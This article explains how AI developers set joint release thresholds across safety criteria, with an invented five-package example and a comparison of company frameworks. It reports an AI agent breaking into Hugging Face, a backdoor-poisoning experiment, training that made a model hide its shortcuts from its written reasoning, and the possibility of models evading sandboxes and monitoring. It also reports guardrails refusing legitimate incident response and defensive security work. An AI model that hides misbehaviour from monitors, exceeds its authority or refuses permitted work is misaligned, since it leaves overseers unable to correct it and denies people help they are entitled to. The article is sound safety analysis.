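# Setting Joint Deployment Thresholds When Safety Mitigations Trade Off Against Each Other

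## Release gates, limits and mitigations: the basic ideas

A release gate is a decision point at which a developer may deploy an AI model only if the model meets stated safety conditions. These might cover how often the model helps with harmful requests or how reliably a monitor catches it misbehaving. To meet the conditions, the developer applies mitigations, which are measures that lower a risk. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring it automatically, and restricting who gets access.

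Mitigations have side effects. A model trained hard to refuse dangerous requests will usually refuse some harmless ones that look similar. So a developer with several safety conditions has to set joint deployment thresholds, which specify what combinations of results are good enough to release the model and whether a very good result on one condition can make up for a poor result on another.

### What a threshold can measure

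Developers use the word "threshold" for several things. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished the two main ones in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A capability threshold describes something a model could do with no mitigations in place, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold describes how likely a harm is and how severe it would be.

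Older safety-critical industries use risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

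Nobody can yet produce figures like these for an AI model with much confidence. Aviation regulators have decades of data on failures they understand well, whereas AI developers have little history to draw on, and a new model may fail in ways no earlier one did. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung nevertheless described two uses for a risk threshold. A developer can compare its risk estimate with the threshold directly, add safety measures if the estimate is too high, and estimate again. Or it can use the risk threshold to help choose a capability threshold, by asking which capabilities would make the risk unacceptable.

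Capability thresholds are the most common type in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The reason it gives is that capabilities are easier to measure than risks and track danger more closely than the amount of computing power used in training, which some policies use as a first filter. But a capability is only a proxy for risk. Two models with the same skill at hacking can pose very different risks, depending on who has access to them and how well defended the likely targets are.

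A capability threshold also does not specify what should happen once a model crosses it. Safeguard requirements specify the protections that a developer must have in place before it goes further. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve developers' policies, lists two recurring kinds: security for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and measures applied to the deployed model.

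For cyberattacks, for example, the capability threshold might be that the model can break into well-defended systems without human help. The risk threshold might be a maximum yearly probability that criminals use the model to cause a billion dollars of damage. The safeguard requirements might include a filter that blocks at least 95% of test requests for attack code. A developer can check the capability threshold and the safeguard requirements in a laboratory, but it has to estimate the risk with a lot of guesswork about the outside world.

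These pieces usually work in sequence. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes an "if-then" sequence. If a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer adds safeguards and then checks whether the remaining risk falls within a second threshold. Crossing the capability threshold therefore triggers further requirements but does not by itself bar release.

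Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was then developing, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the rules described here may be out of date.

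### Residual risk, packages and profiles

Risk managers distinguish inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, from residual risk, the level after mitigation. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google first assesses what a model could do without mitigations. If the model reaches one of the listed capability levels, Google applies mitigations, tests how well they work, and then decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

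A filter changes what users can get out of a model, and therefore the residual risk, without making the model less capable. A gate therefore has to apply to a release package, meaning the model together with the exact mitigations it would ship with. The same model behind two different filters makes two packages, and one may pass while the other fails.

A package passes or fails the gate based on criteria, each of which is one measured aspect of safety, such as the share of harmful requests the model complies with. A limit is the worst value a package can have on a criterion and still pass. A package's risk profile lists its values on all the criteria, without combining them into a total.

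Developers mostly set limits one at a time, each for a particular danger. Google says the mitigations in its framework are those needed to reach acceptable risk "relative just to the specific" capability level, and adds that other considerations may call for stricter ones. Setting limits separately lets biologists work out what would make help with pathogens tolerable without first resolving disagreements about hacking. It also lets outsiders check each limit on its own.

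A mitigation for one risk can also change a different risk. This change is called a cross-risk effect. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) examines these effects among safety, fairness and privacy in language models, and observes that broad evaluations typically assess each dimension independently or consider only the trade-off between risk and usefulness. If a developer strengthens one mitigation until the risk it targets is within its limit, another risk may exceed its own limit, and fixing that may then worsen the first.

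Gates therefore need a rule for judging the whole profile, but there is no settled one. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' frameworks focus on accepting or rejecting individual risks, and often leave the combination of risks implicit or unaddressed. They write that it is not even clear whether one unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable. Other fields have formal methods for weighing several criteria, but their suitability for frontier AI remains largely untested.

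### Why refusing legitimate work is a safety matter

For some kinds of legitimate work, the share that a model refuses belongs in a safety gate. This criterion is less obvious than some others because refusing legitimate work looks at first like a quality problem, to be weighed against safety rather than included in it.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered an intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, in its production systems. Axios later identified the model behind the breach as an unreleased one from OpenAI. To reconstruct what the intruder had done, Hugging Face's staff needed a language model to read a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure*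 (2026) that such guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which Fortune (2026) describes as an open-source model built by the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

This account comes from the company itself, which does not name the models that refused. Hugging Face had the hardware and skill to run a substitute, so the refusals may have done it little harm. A victim without those resources would have been worse off. The company added that it did not see the episode as an argument against safety measures on hosted models, which seems right, because the same guardrails presumably stop some real attackers. Still, the episode shows that a refusal can hinder people who are trying to contain a harm but does not affect an attacker who uses a model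 without guardrails.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request served a legitimate purpose, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers that avoid any usable detail as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs.

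The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students stated that they had authorisation, against 11.6% of other requests. Refusals fell when the researchers reworded the refused prompts to remove the statement. One possible explanation is that attackers often make false claims of this kind, and models have learned to distrust them.

The three models in the study date from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often current models refuse. The Hugging Face episode suggests that the problem persisted two years later. It may also matter more as models act for longer without supervision. A person whose request is refused can rephrase it or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues point out that an automated defender may fail and leave a system exposed while reporting the task as complete. They argue that evaluations should count wrongful refusals alongside harmful compliance.

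Many wrongful refusals endanger nobody. A novelist who cannot get help with a poisoning scene is annoyed but no less safe. A single percentage for "legitimate work refused" combines that novelist with a hospital refused help while its network is under attack, and a careful developer would want to separate them. But if the gate left out wrongful refusals altogether, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score for harmful compliance, and nothing in the gate would count against it.

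### An example with five packages

The packages and numbers in the following example are invented. They let readers try different rules for combining criteria on the same figures.

Suppose a developer must choose among five release packages and has set limits on four criteria. Each criterion is a percentage measured with the mitigations in place, and lower is better.

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful test requests that the package complies with. For the monitoring criterion, the developer stages cases of misbehaviour and counts how many the monitor misses when it examines the model's reasoning and actions. This measures monitorability, which is how well people or automated monitors can detect a model's misbehaviour. The authority criterion counts the agent tasks, in which the model acts on a computer by itself, where it exceeds its permissions, for instance by using a password that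 nobody gave it for that purpose. The last criterion is the share of legitimate work that the package refuses or stops partway.

| Package | Harmful requests complied with | Staged misbehaviour the monitor misses | Agent tasks in which the model exceeds its authority | Legitimate work refused or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Limit* | *5* | *20* | *2* | *6* |
| A: light safeguards | 9 | 12 | 3.0 | 2 |
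| B: heavy refusal training | 3 | 14 | 2.5 | 9 |
| C: training that penalises shortcuts visible in written reasoning | 4 | 30 | 1.0 | 5 |
| D: moderate measures tuned to the limits | 4.8 | 19 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| E: a new training method whose model writes out less reasoning | 1 | 21 | 0.5 | 3 |

Each row is a risk profile, and comparing rows shows the cross-risk effects. Because of heavy refusal training, B complies with harmful requests a third as often as A, but it refuses or stops more than four times as much legitimate work. C's model exceeds its authority a third as often as A's, but its monitor misses two and a half times as much as A's does.

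These numbers are test results that stand in for risks, not measures of likelihood and severity. A point in one column may matter more than a point in another. Depending on the test set, one extra harmful request in a hundred could mean a rude joke or help with a weapon. Real measurements would also be uncertain. With 400 staged cases, the standard error on a miss rate of 20% is two percentage points, so the developer could not reliably tell D's 19 from E's 21. For now the example treats every figure as exact.

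On those figures, A and B each break two limits. C breaks only the monitoring limit, but by ten points. D is the only package that meets all four, with narrow margins of 0.2 points on harmful compliance, 1 on monitoring, 0.1 on authority and 0.2 on legitimate work.

E misses the monitoring limit by one point but is far better than D on the other three criteria. It complies with about a fifth as many harmful requests, exceeds its authority about a quarter as often, and refuses or stops roughly half as much legitimate work.

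## How a mitigation for one risk changes other risks

The cross-risk effects in the five packages are fictional, but researchers have documented many real ones. Much of the early work concerned classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In adversarial training, for example, the developer trains a classifier on inputs that somebody has subtly altered to fool it, until it handles them correctly. This makes the classifier more secure against such inputs, but it weakens privacy by making membership inference easier. An outsider can tell more reliably whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which could reveal that the person used a dating app if the data came from one.

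Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed such cases. They conjectured that side effects come from overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data, and from memorisation, where a single training record noticeably changes the model's output. Defences change how much a model overfits or memorises, and many attacks depend on one or the other. For instance, adversarial training widens the gap between how a classifier treats training records and new ones, and membership inference exploits that gap. Developers can use the conjecture to guess at side effects before measuring them. Duddu and colleagues used it to predict two that nobody had studied, and confirmed both in experiments.

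A guess like this gives the direction of a side effect but not its size, which can depend on how strong the attack is. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) presented a software library for measuring side effects and tried it on a three-billion-parameter Llama language model. They planted a backdoor by adding a trigger word to some of the training examples, so that the model gave the attacker's chosen answer whenever the word appeared. They then retrained it with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training record can influence a model.

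Differential privacy is not meant to stop backdoors, but it stopped this one when few records were poisoned. With 67 poisoned records among 67,349, the backdoor's success rate fell from 98.9% to 2.0%. With 673 poisoned records it fell only to about 50%, and with 3,367 it stayed at 98.6%. Differential privacy limits each record's influence, which does little when thousands of poisoned records push the model in the same direction. A developer who tested only one attack size could have concluded that differential privacy nearly eliminates the backdoor or that it has no effect.

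### Measuring side effects in language models

*One Risk Down, Another Up* covers far more combinations of defence and risk. Its method, CrossRiskEval, gives each language model nine scores, and a higher score is always worse.

| Area | Score | What a higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Toxicity | The model writes more toxic text |
| Safety | Misuse | It refuses fewer requests for help with illegal acts |
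| Safety | Exaggerated safety | It refuses more harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | It fails more often to tell stereotypes from their opposites |
| Fairness | Bias agreement | It agrees with more stereotyped statements |
| Fairness | Bias query | It refuses fewer questions that assume a stereotype |
| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Its judgements about privacy are further from people's |
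| Privacy | Privacy query | It refuses fewer direct requests for private information |
| Privacy | Privacy leakage | It gives away more real email addresses under a data-extraction attack |

The researchers applied six published defences to each of three open models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Two of the defences target safety, two fairness and two privacy. To these 18 defended models they added 14 that the inventors of various defences had released themselves. They ran each defended model and its undefended original five times, with the same prompts and matching random seeds, and calculated the relative change in each score:

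$$\text{relative change} = \frac{\text{mean score after} - \text{mean score before}}{\text{mean score before}} \times 100\%$$

A paired t-test on the five pairs of runs then classified each change in a risk that the defence did not target. A significant increase (p < 0.05) is a conflict, a significant decrease is a synergy, and anything else is inconclusive.

Each of the 32 models has six scores outside the area its defence targets, which gives 192 comparisons. The researchers excluded 26 in which the score started at 0.05 or less and moved by less than 0.05, because even a tiny change in such a low score is a large percentage change. Of the remaining 166, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant side effect.

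| Models | Comparisons | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 that the researchers defended | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 that the defences' inventors released | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All 32 | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Another risk got worse in half of all comparisons. Helpful and harmful side effects were almost equally common among the researchers' own 18 models, but harmful ones outnumbered helpful ones five to one among the released models. The released models differ from each other in too many ways to isolate the cause.

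A defence's side effects depend on its method and the base model, as well as the risk it targets. NPO and RMU are both privacy defences that make a model unlearn information, but on the smallest Llama model, NPO raised the misuse score from 0.37 to 0.50, while RMU lowered it to 0.34. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards preferred answers and was used here as a safety defence, worsened the privacy agreement score by 28.3% on the smallest Llama but improved it by 8.9% on the larger Llama and by 3.3% on Gemma. A developer therefore cannot rely on results from another model to predict a defence's side effects.

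Fairness defences also harmed privacy more often than privacy defences harmed fairness. In the researchers' own 18 models, fairness defences made privacy worse in 14 of 17 comparisons and better in two, while privacy defences made fairness worse in five of 15 and better in six. A developer with little time for testing would do well to recheck privacy after every fairness fix.

The researchers tested whether any further training would change a model's scores like this. They picked four cases in which a defence had raised another risk, and trained the same base models on school mathematics problems for a similar number of steps. In two cases, the mathematics training lowered the risk that the defence had raised. In the other two, it raised that risk, but only about a third as much as the defence had. Some of the side effect in those two cases may therefore come from further training in general.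 Four hand-picked cases don't show how common this is.

### Side effects that a weak test misses

One of the released models is a version of Mistral that went through Safe Unlearning, a defence against harmful requests. Both it and the original Mistral refused every direct request for private information, so this test showed no effect on privacy. But under a data-extraction attack, which prompts the model to complete real people's email addresses, the leakage score rose from 0.338 to 0.541, an increase of 60.1%. On the smallest Llama model, the same defence improved the direct-request score by 31.4% but worsened leakage by 13.0%.

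A gate applies its limit to a test score, so the choice of test matters. If the privacy test uses direct requests, the Mistral package passes with a perfect score even though it leaks more than it did before the safety work.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a more awkward case that Google came across by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a high score without properly doing the task) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

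Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the fuller account, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and was not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so the model was not taking fewer shortcuts. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in the first run.

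Package C in the invented example deliberately uses this kind of training. If its developer counted shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning, the training would seem to have worked. The damage is visible only because the gate has a separate monitoring criterion, which C fails.

### How far the numbers carry

The CrossRiskEval paper describes no correction for running 166 significance tests. At the 5% level, about eight would come out significant by chance if no defence had any side effect. A correction would remove some borderline results, but chance alone cannot plausibly produce 128 significant results.

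A more serious limitation is that the researchers did not retrain each defended model for each of the five runs, so the runs differ only in the randomness of the model's answers. Their test can therefore show that one defended copy differs from its original, but not that applying the same defence again would have the same effect. Very small differences also pass the test when answers barely vary between runs. Beaver-7B, one of the released models, counts as a synergy for privacy because its leakage score fell from 0.516 to 0.500, a drop that would change few developers' release decisions.

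The models have between one and 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with the models that gates are for. The researchers also left out external filters, which are a large part of many release packages. An external filter does not change the model's weights, so it should not make the model memorise more or agree with more stereotypes, though it can still refuse legitimate work. The 77.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate for a leading developer's release package. The finding that side effects vary so much in direction will probably hold up better, and it is a reason to measure the whole risk profile again after every change.

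Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) tested models under conditions closer to what users encounter. In *aiXamine*, they ran 46 tests on 121 models, including GPT-5 and Claude-4.5, with the providers' content filters on. They grouped the results into nine scores, with higher scores being better. Models that resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) tended to refuse more harmless requests. The correlation between the scores for resisting jailbreaks and for avoiding such refusals was −0.39 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to −0.20). The score for general safety alignment, which covers how models handle harmful content, had a correlation of −0.22 with the score for avoiding such refusals.

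Deniz and colleagues call this a "safety tax", but a correlation of −0.39 allows for many exceptions. In their results, for example, jailbreak resistance rose from 70.5 to 98.5 between Claude-3.5 and Claude-4.5, and the score for avoiding needless refusals also rose, from 67.2 to 82.3. The usual trade-off appeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5, where jailbreak resistance rose from 51.4 to 90.2 and the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 94.4 to 87.9.

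Privacy was nearly independent of the other scores. Its correlations with them averaged 0.13 in absolute value, and six of the eight were not statistically significant. The main exception was a moderate correlation of 0.38 with safety alignment. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, had the highest jailbreak resistance, 99.5, but a privacy score of only 48.4. GPT-4o had the best privacy score, 91.1, despite weak jailbreak resistance.

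The near-independence of privacy in aiXamine is compatible with CrossRiskEval, where defences against other risks often changed privacy. CrossRiskEval compares the same model before and after a change, while aiXamine compares finished models that differ in nearly everything. If safety work improves privacy in some models and harms it in others, the effects can be large in each model and still largely cancel in a comparison across 121 models. A developer setting a gate has to test privacy separately, because good results on other risks provide very little evidence about it.

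Averages can hide such changes. GPT-5 scored 3.8 points higher than GPT-4o overall but 21.7 points lower on privacy. An average within a single criterion can also hide weaknesses. Across models, the gap between the best and worst category within a jailbreak test averaged 47 points, so a model with a decent average may have almost no resistance to one type of attack.

### Which trade-offs better engineering can remove

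Some trade-offs are by-products of a particular training method, and a better method can shrink them. CrossRiskEval looked for a mechanism in seven cases by identifying neurons in the undefended models that influenced both the risk a defence targeted and the risk it changed by accident. Raising the activity of some of these neurons lowered one risk and increased the other. Defence training shifted these neurons more than comparable ones. In the five cases where another risk had grown, resetting the neurons' activity to its original level removed between 21.5% and 94.8% of the increase.

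They then tried to prevent the problem with Conflict-Aware Freezing, which keeps the weights of these neurons fixed during defence training and lets the rest of the model adapt. In five cases, freezing 52 to 165 neurons removed 35% to 196% of the unwanted increase in the second risk. A figure above 100% means that the second risk ended up lower than before the defence. With freezing, NPO raised the smallest Llama model's misuse score to 0.42 instead of 0.50. Every defence still met its original target, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the undefended model's.

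This is encouraging, though the developer has to know which side effect to look for. The published results for freezing cover one unwanted side effect per case, so other risks may have changed unnoticed. Still, these results and the improvement from Claude-3.5 to Claude-4.5 suggest that not every observed trade-off is unavoidable.

No training method can remove a trade-off that arises because two people send the same request for different reasons. For example, in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it declined. When they wrote instead that they suspected a coworker of planning to make them unhappy and asked what strategies to expect, the model gave them a list, which a bully could get by sending the same message.

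A smarter model might look for an answer that helps only the victim. Mattsson and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, such an answer does not always exist.

### A limit on public advice

Their model is a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker, so whatever one side gains the other loses. A table lists the defender's actions as rows and the attacker's as columns, and each cell gives the defender's payoff. Either side may choose at random among several actions. The defender's best strategy is the mixture of actions that guarantees the highest average payoff whatever the attacker does, and the attacker's best is the mixture that keeps that payoff as low as possible. Both players know the table, but it may be too large for them to solve, and an AI that can solve it gives advice.

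The theorem concerns three conditions:

1. **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the advice lets the defender work out the best defending strategy.
2. **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the advice leaves the attacker unable to work out the best attacking strategy.
3. **No situational awareness.** The AI cannot tell the players apart, so both receive the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

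These cannot all hold if the attacker can solve every problem that the defender can, and can also solve systems of linear equations.

The proof starts from advice that satisfies the first and third conditions. The defender can use it to find the best defending strategy. The attacker has the same advice and at least as much ability, so the attacker can find that strategy too. From there the attacker needs only simple steps. The strategy reveals which rows the defender mixes between; call this set $I$. The attacker checks which columns do best against the mixture; call this set $J$. In almost all games, $I$ and $J$ have the same number of members. The attacker's best strategy uses only the columns in $J$, and it makes every row in $I$ equally good for the defender. If $A_{ij}$ is the payoff in row $i$ and column $j$, $q_j$ is the probability of choosing column $j$, and $v$ is the defender's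 average payoff, then

$$\sum_{j \in J} A_{ij}\, q_j = v \quad \text{for every } i \in I, \qquad \sum_{j \in J} q_j = 1.$$

This is a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, and the attacker can solve it. Since the same steps work in every such game, the second condition fails.

Solving the game from scratch is hard mainly because nobody knows in advance which actions belong in the best mixture, but the attacker can learn this from the defender's strategy. The result is interesting only if solving a large game is harder than solving linear equations, which complexity theorists conjecture but have not proved. Otherwise the attacker would not need the defender's strategy.

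If the attacker does need it, any two of the conditions can hold together, because the AI can tell only the defender, publish the strategy for both, or say nothing. But the theorem describes what the attacker can calculate and does not measure how much damage follows.

A second example from Mattsson and colleagues is numerical. A treasure worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two places, and the defender and attacker each choose one place to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. If both or neither do, they split it. With no advice, each gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it and has to share only when the attacker guesses correctly, which gives the defender an average of 3/4. If both hear the advice, both go to the right place and get 1/2 each, so the defender does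 no better than with no advice.

The theorem assumes a zero-sum game, and few real disputes are zero-sum. The authors chose such games because helpfulness and harmfulness have precise definitions there. A hospital defending its network against criminals is fairly close to zero-sum, but a novelist asking about poisons has no opponent, so the theorem does not apply. It also covers only advice that is good enough for the best possible defence in every game, and developers rarely promise that much.

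Less ambitious advice can sometimes help only the defender, even when it is public. Mattsson and colleagues construct a game with four equally likely situations. In two of them only the defender's choice affects the result, and in the other two only the attacker's does. If the AI announces every situation to both players, the defender averages 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it announces the situation to both only when the defender's choice matters, the defender's average rises to 3/4. This resembles advising a bullied employee to keep notes and talk to a trusted colleague, which is of little use to the bully. The approach works only when the facts that help the defender are separate from those that help the attacker. Exploit code, which Hugging Face's staff needed help reading, is useful to both sides.

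### What verified access changes

A developer can also drop the third condition by verifying who is asking. Leading developers already do this when they give approved organisations early access to a model. In the treasure game, perfect verification raises the defender's average from 1/2 to 3/4. If the attacker gets past verification one time in five, the defender's average is 0.8 × 3/4 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.7.

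Verification is more useful when the defender's role is harder to fake. Anyone can write a sentence claiming authorisation, as students did in the cyber defence competition. A check on an organisation's identity is harder to get past, though an attacker can steal an account or behave well for months to earn trust. Verification can also increase privacy risks, because the developer has to collect information about its users.

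Outside zero-sum games, even advice that reaches only the defender can backfire, because the attacker may anticipate it and change plans. In one of Mattsson and colleagues' games, the defender's payoff falls from 3 to 2 when a well-informed AI that shares the defender's goals becomes available. The example is contrived, but it shows that verified access needs testing like any other mitigation.

Package B refuses or stops 9% of legitimate work, against a limit of 6%. Suppose that two of those nine percentage points come from harmless requests that look suspicious, and seven come from legitimate requests worded the same way as attackers' requests. Better training could recover the first two points, but B would still be over the limit at 7%. To reduce the figure further, the developer could let the model answer some of the identically worded requests, which would raise harmful compliance from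 3% towards its own limit of 5%. Or it could verify hospital security teams and answer those requests only for them. That would create a new release package, which the developer would have to measure again on all four criteria.

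## How AI developers combine safety criteria now

After measuring a package on every criterion, a developer still has to decide whether the results as a whole are good enough. The safety frameworks that leading companies publish specify who makes this decision and which risks they must consider. They give much less guidance on whether a good result for one risk can offset a poor result for another.

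### Who decides

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends a decision. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, including whether to accept the residual risk, and can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse that decision.

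Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Afterwards, they normally inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that helps appoint the directors. Both bodies must approve if the argument for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk, meaning that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other companies' models already pose.

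Google also leaves the decision to its own governance bodies. Companies can sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs still judges for itself whether a model's risks are acceptable, but it has to report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. Under all four frameworks, the company that wants to release a model also judges whether the model is safe enough.

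### One danger at a time

OpenAI's framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold in one of them needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

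The word "associated" ties each requirement to one danger. If a model reaches High in both biology and cybersecurity, excellent protection against bioweapons does not reduce what OpenAI must do about hacking. Taken literally, this is an all-limits rule, under which a package passes only if it meets every limit. OpenAI states the limits in words rather than numbers.

According to one passage in OpenAI's framework, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. The framework has no similar passage about how a safeguard against one danger could make another worse.

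Anthropic's policy lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems (those with harmful goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry be held to the standard of a "strong argument" that each danger is under control. For each danger, it analyses the residual risk and discusses whether it meets that standard itself.

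The capability thresholds can be much more precise than that standard. One way to cross the threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power that normally grows ninefold in a year would instead grow about 81-fold. There is no comparable figure for how strong a "strong argument" has to be.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* likewise sets mitigations for each capability level separately. The EU Code requires a company to define acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it identifies, usually as measurable tiers, and to leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The company chooses the tiers and the margin.

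### Judging the total

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no step for judging total risk across its three areas, so a model that barely meets the requirements in all three gets the same treatment as one that meets them easily. The "holistic judgment" the framework calls for is about whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

This may change. In August 2026, after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI thought the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The rewrite was apparently unfinished on 28 September, when OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it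 was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Even if OpenAI coordinates its safeguards, it could still assess each danger separately and not judge the total risk.

Anthropic's policy requires an "overall risk assessment", followed by an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks, and the company publishes both in risk reports. The policy gives no method for combining four separate assessments into one. Anthropic writes these reports every three to six months and covers all its public models at once, so the overall assessment does not normally determine whether a single package can be deployed. However, the company publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

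Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to reach a verdict on one danger, misalignment. These include the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The company treats the claims as steps in an argument and states likelihoods in words such as "somewhat unlikely". It does not score the claims and add them up.

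The EU Code has the clearest rule on overall risk. A company that signs it must determine whether each systemic risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable, and may go ahead only if they are. But the company must devise and justify its own method for judging the overall risk.

OpenAI has written a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that the EU's AI Act covers. According to that document, the two frameworks overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently. The same model may therefore have to meet two differently worded sets of criteria.

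### When one result can make up for another

OpenAI's framework allows a good deal of substitution within a single danger. The company identifies the plausible ways in which the harm could happen and has to address every one, but it can do so with "one or more" of several claims. For misuse, there are three:

- **Robustness:** users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model.
- **Usage monitoring:** the company catches malicious users before they do too much harm.
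- **Trust-based access:** the people who have access will not misuse it.

A model whose refusal training sometimes fails could still pass if monitoring catches malicious users in time. For harm by a misaligned model, OpenAI lists five possible claims. It can argue, for example, that the model reliably acts on human values, that oversight would catch the model if it did not, or that the model lacks the permissions to do damage.

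In the invented example, package E narrowly misses the monitoring limit, so it fails if all four limits are binding. But its model rarely exceeds its authority, and under a structure like OpenAI's, the developer could present that as evidence of alignment. E might then pass despite its weaker monitoring.

The substitution works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the developer counted breaches of authority by reading the model's reasoning, weak monitoring would undermine the evidence for both alignment and oversight.

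OpenAI's framework has no provision for offsetting one danger against another. Anthropic's policy allows benefits to justify risks, but leaves open whether a very low risk from bioweapons can offset a higher one from misalignment. The EU Code requires each risk to be acceptable by itself, so a low risk in one area can't make up for an unacceptable risk in another.

OpenAI may also reduce its safeguards in a risk area if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

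| Framework | Who decides | Is each danger judged alone? | Is total risk judged? | Can a gain offset a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 | Chief executive or designee; the board can reverse | Yes: associated risks must be "sufficiently minimized" | Not across areas | Between safeguards for the same danger |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must approve some cases | Yes, as one part of the assessment | Yes: "overall risk assessment" | Benefits can justify risks; no rule between dangers |
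| Google, *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 | Google's governance bodies | Yes, for each capability level | No method for combining levels | No rule between dangers |
| EU Code of Practice | The company that signs it | Yes, by criteria the company sets | Yes: "the overall systemic risk" | Not if any single risk is unacceptable |

### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no safeguard standard for that level. It required OpenAI to halt further development until the company had specified one, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, had already pointed out that OpenAI had not worked out how it would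 respond to Critical capabilities.

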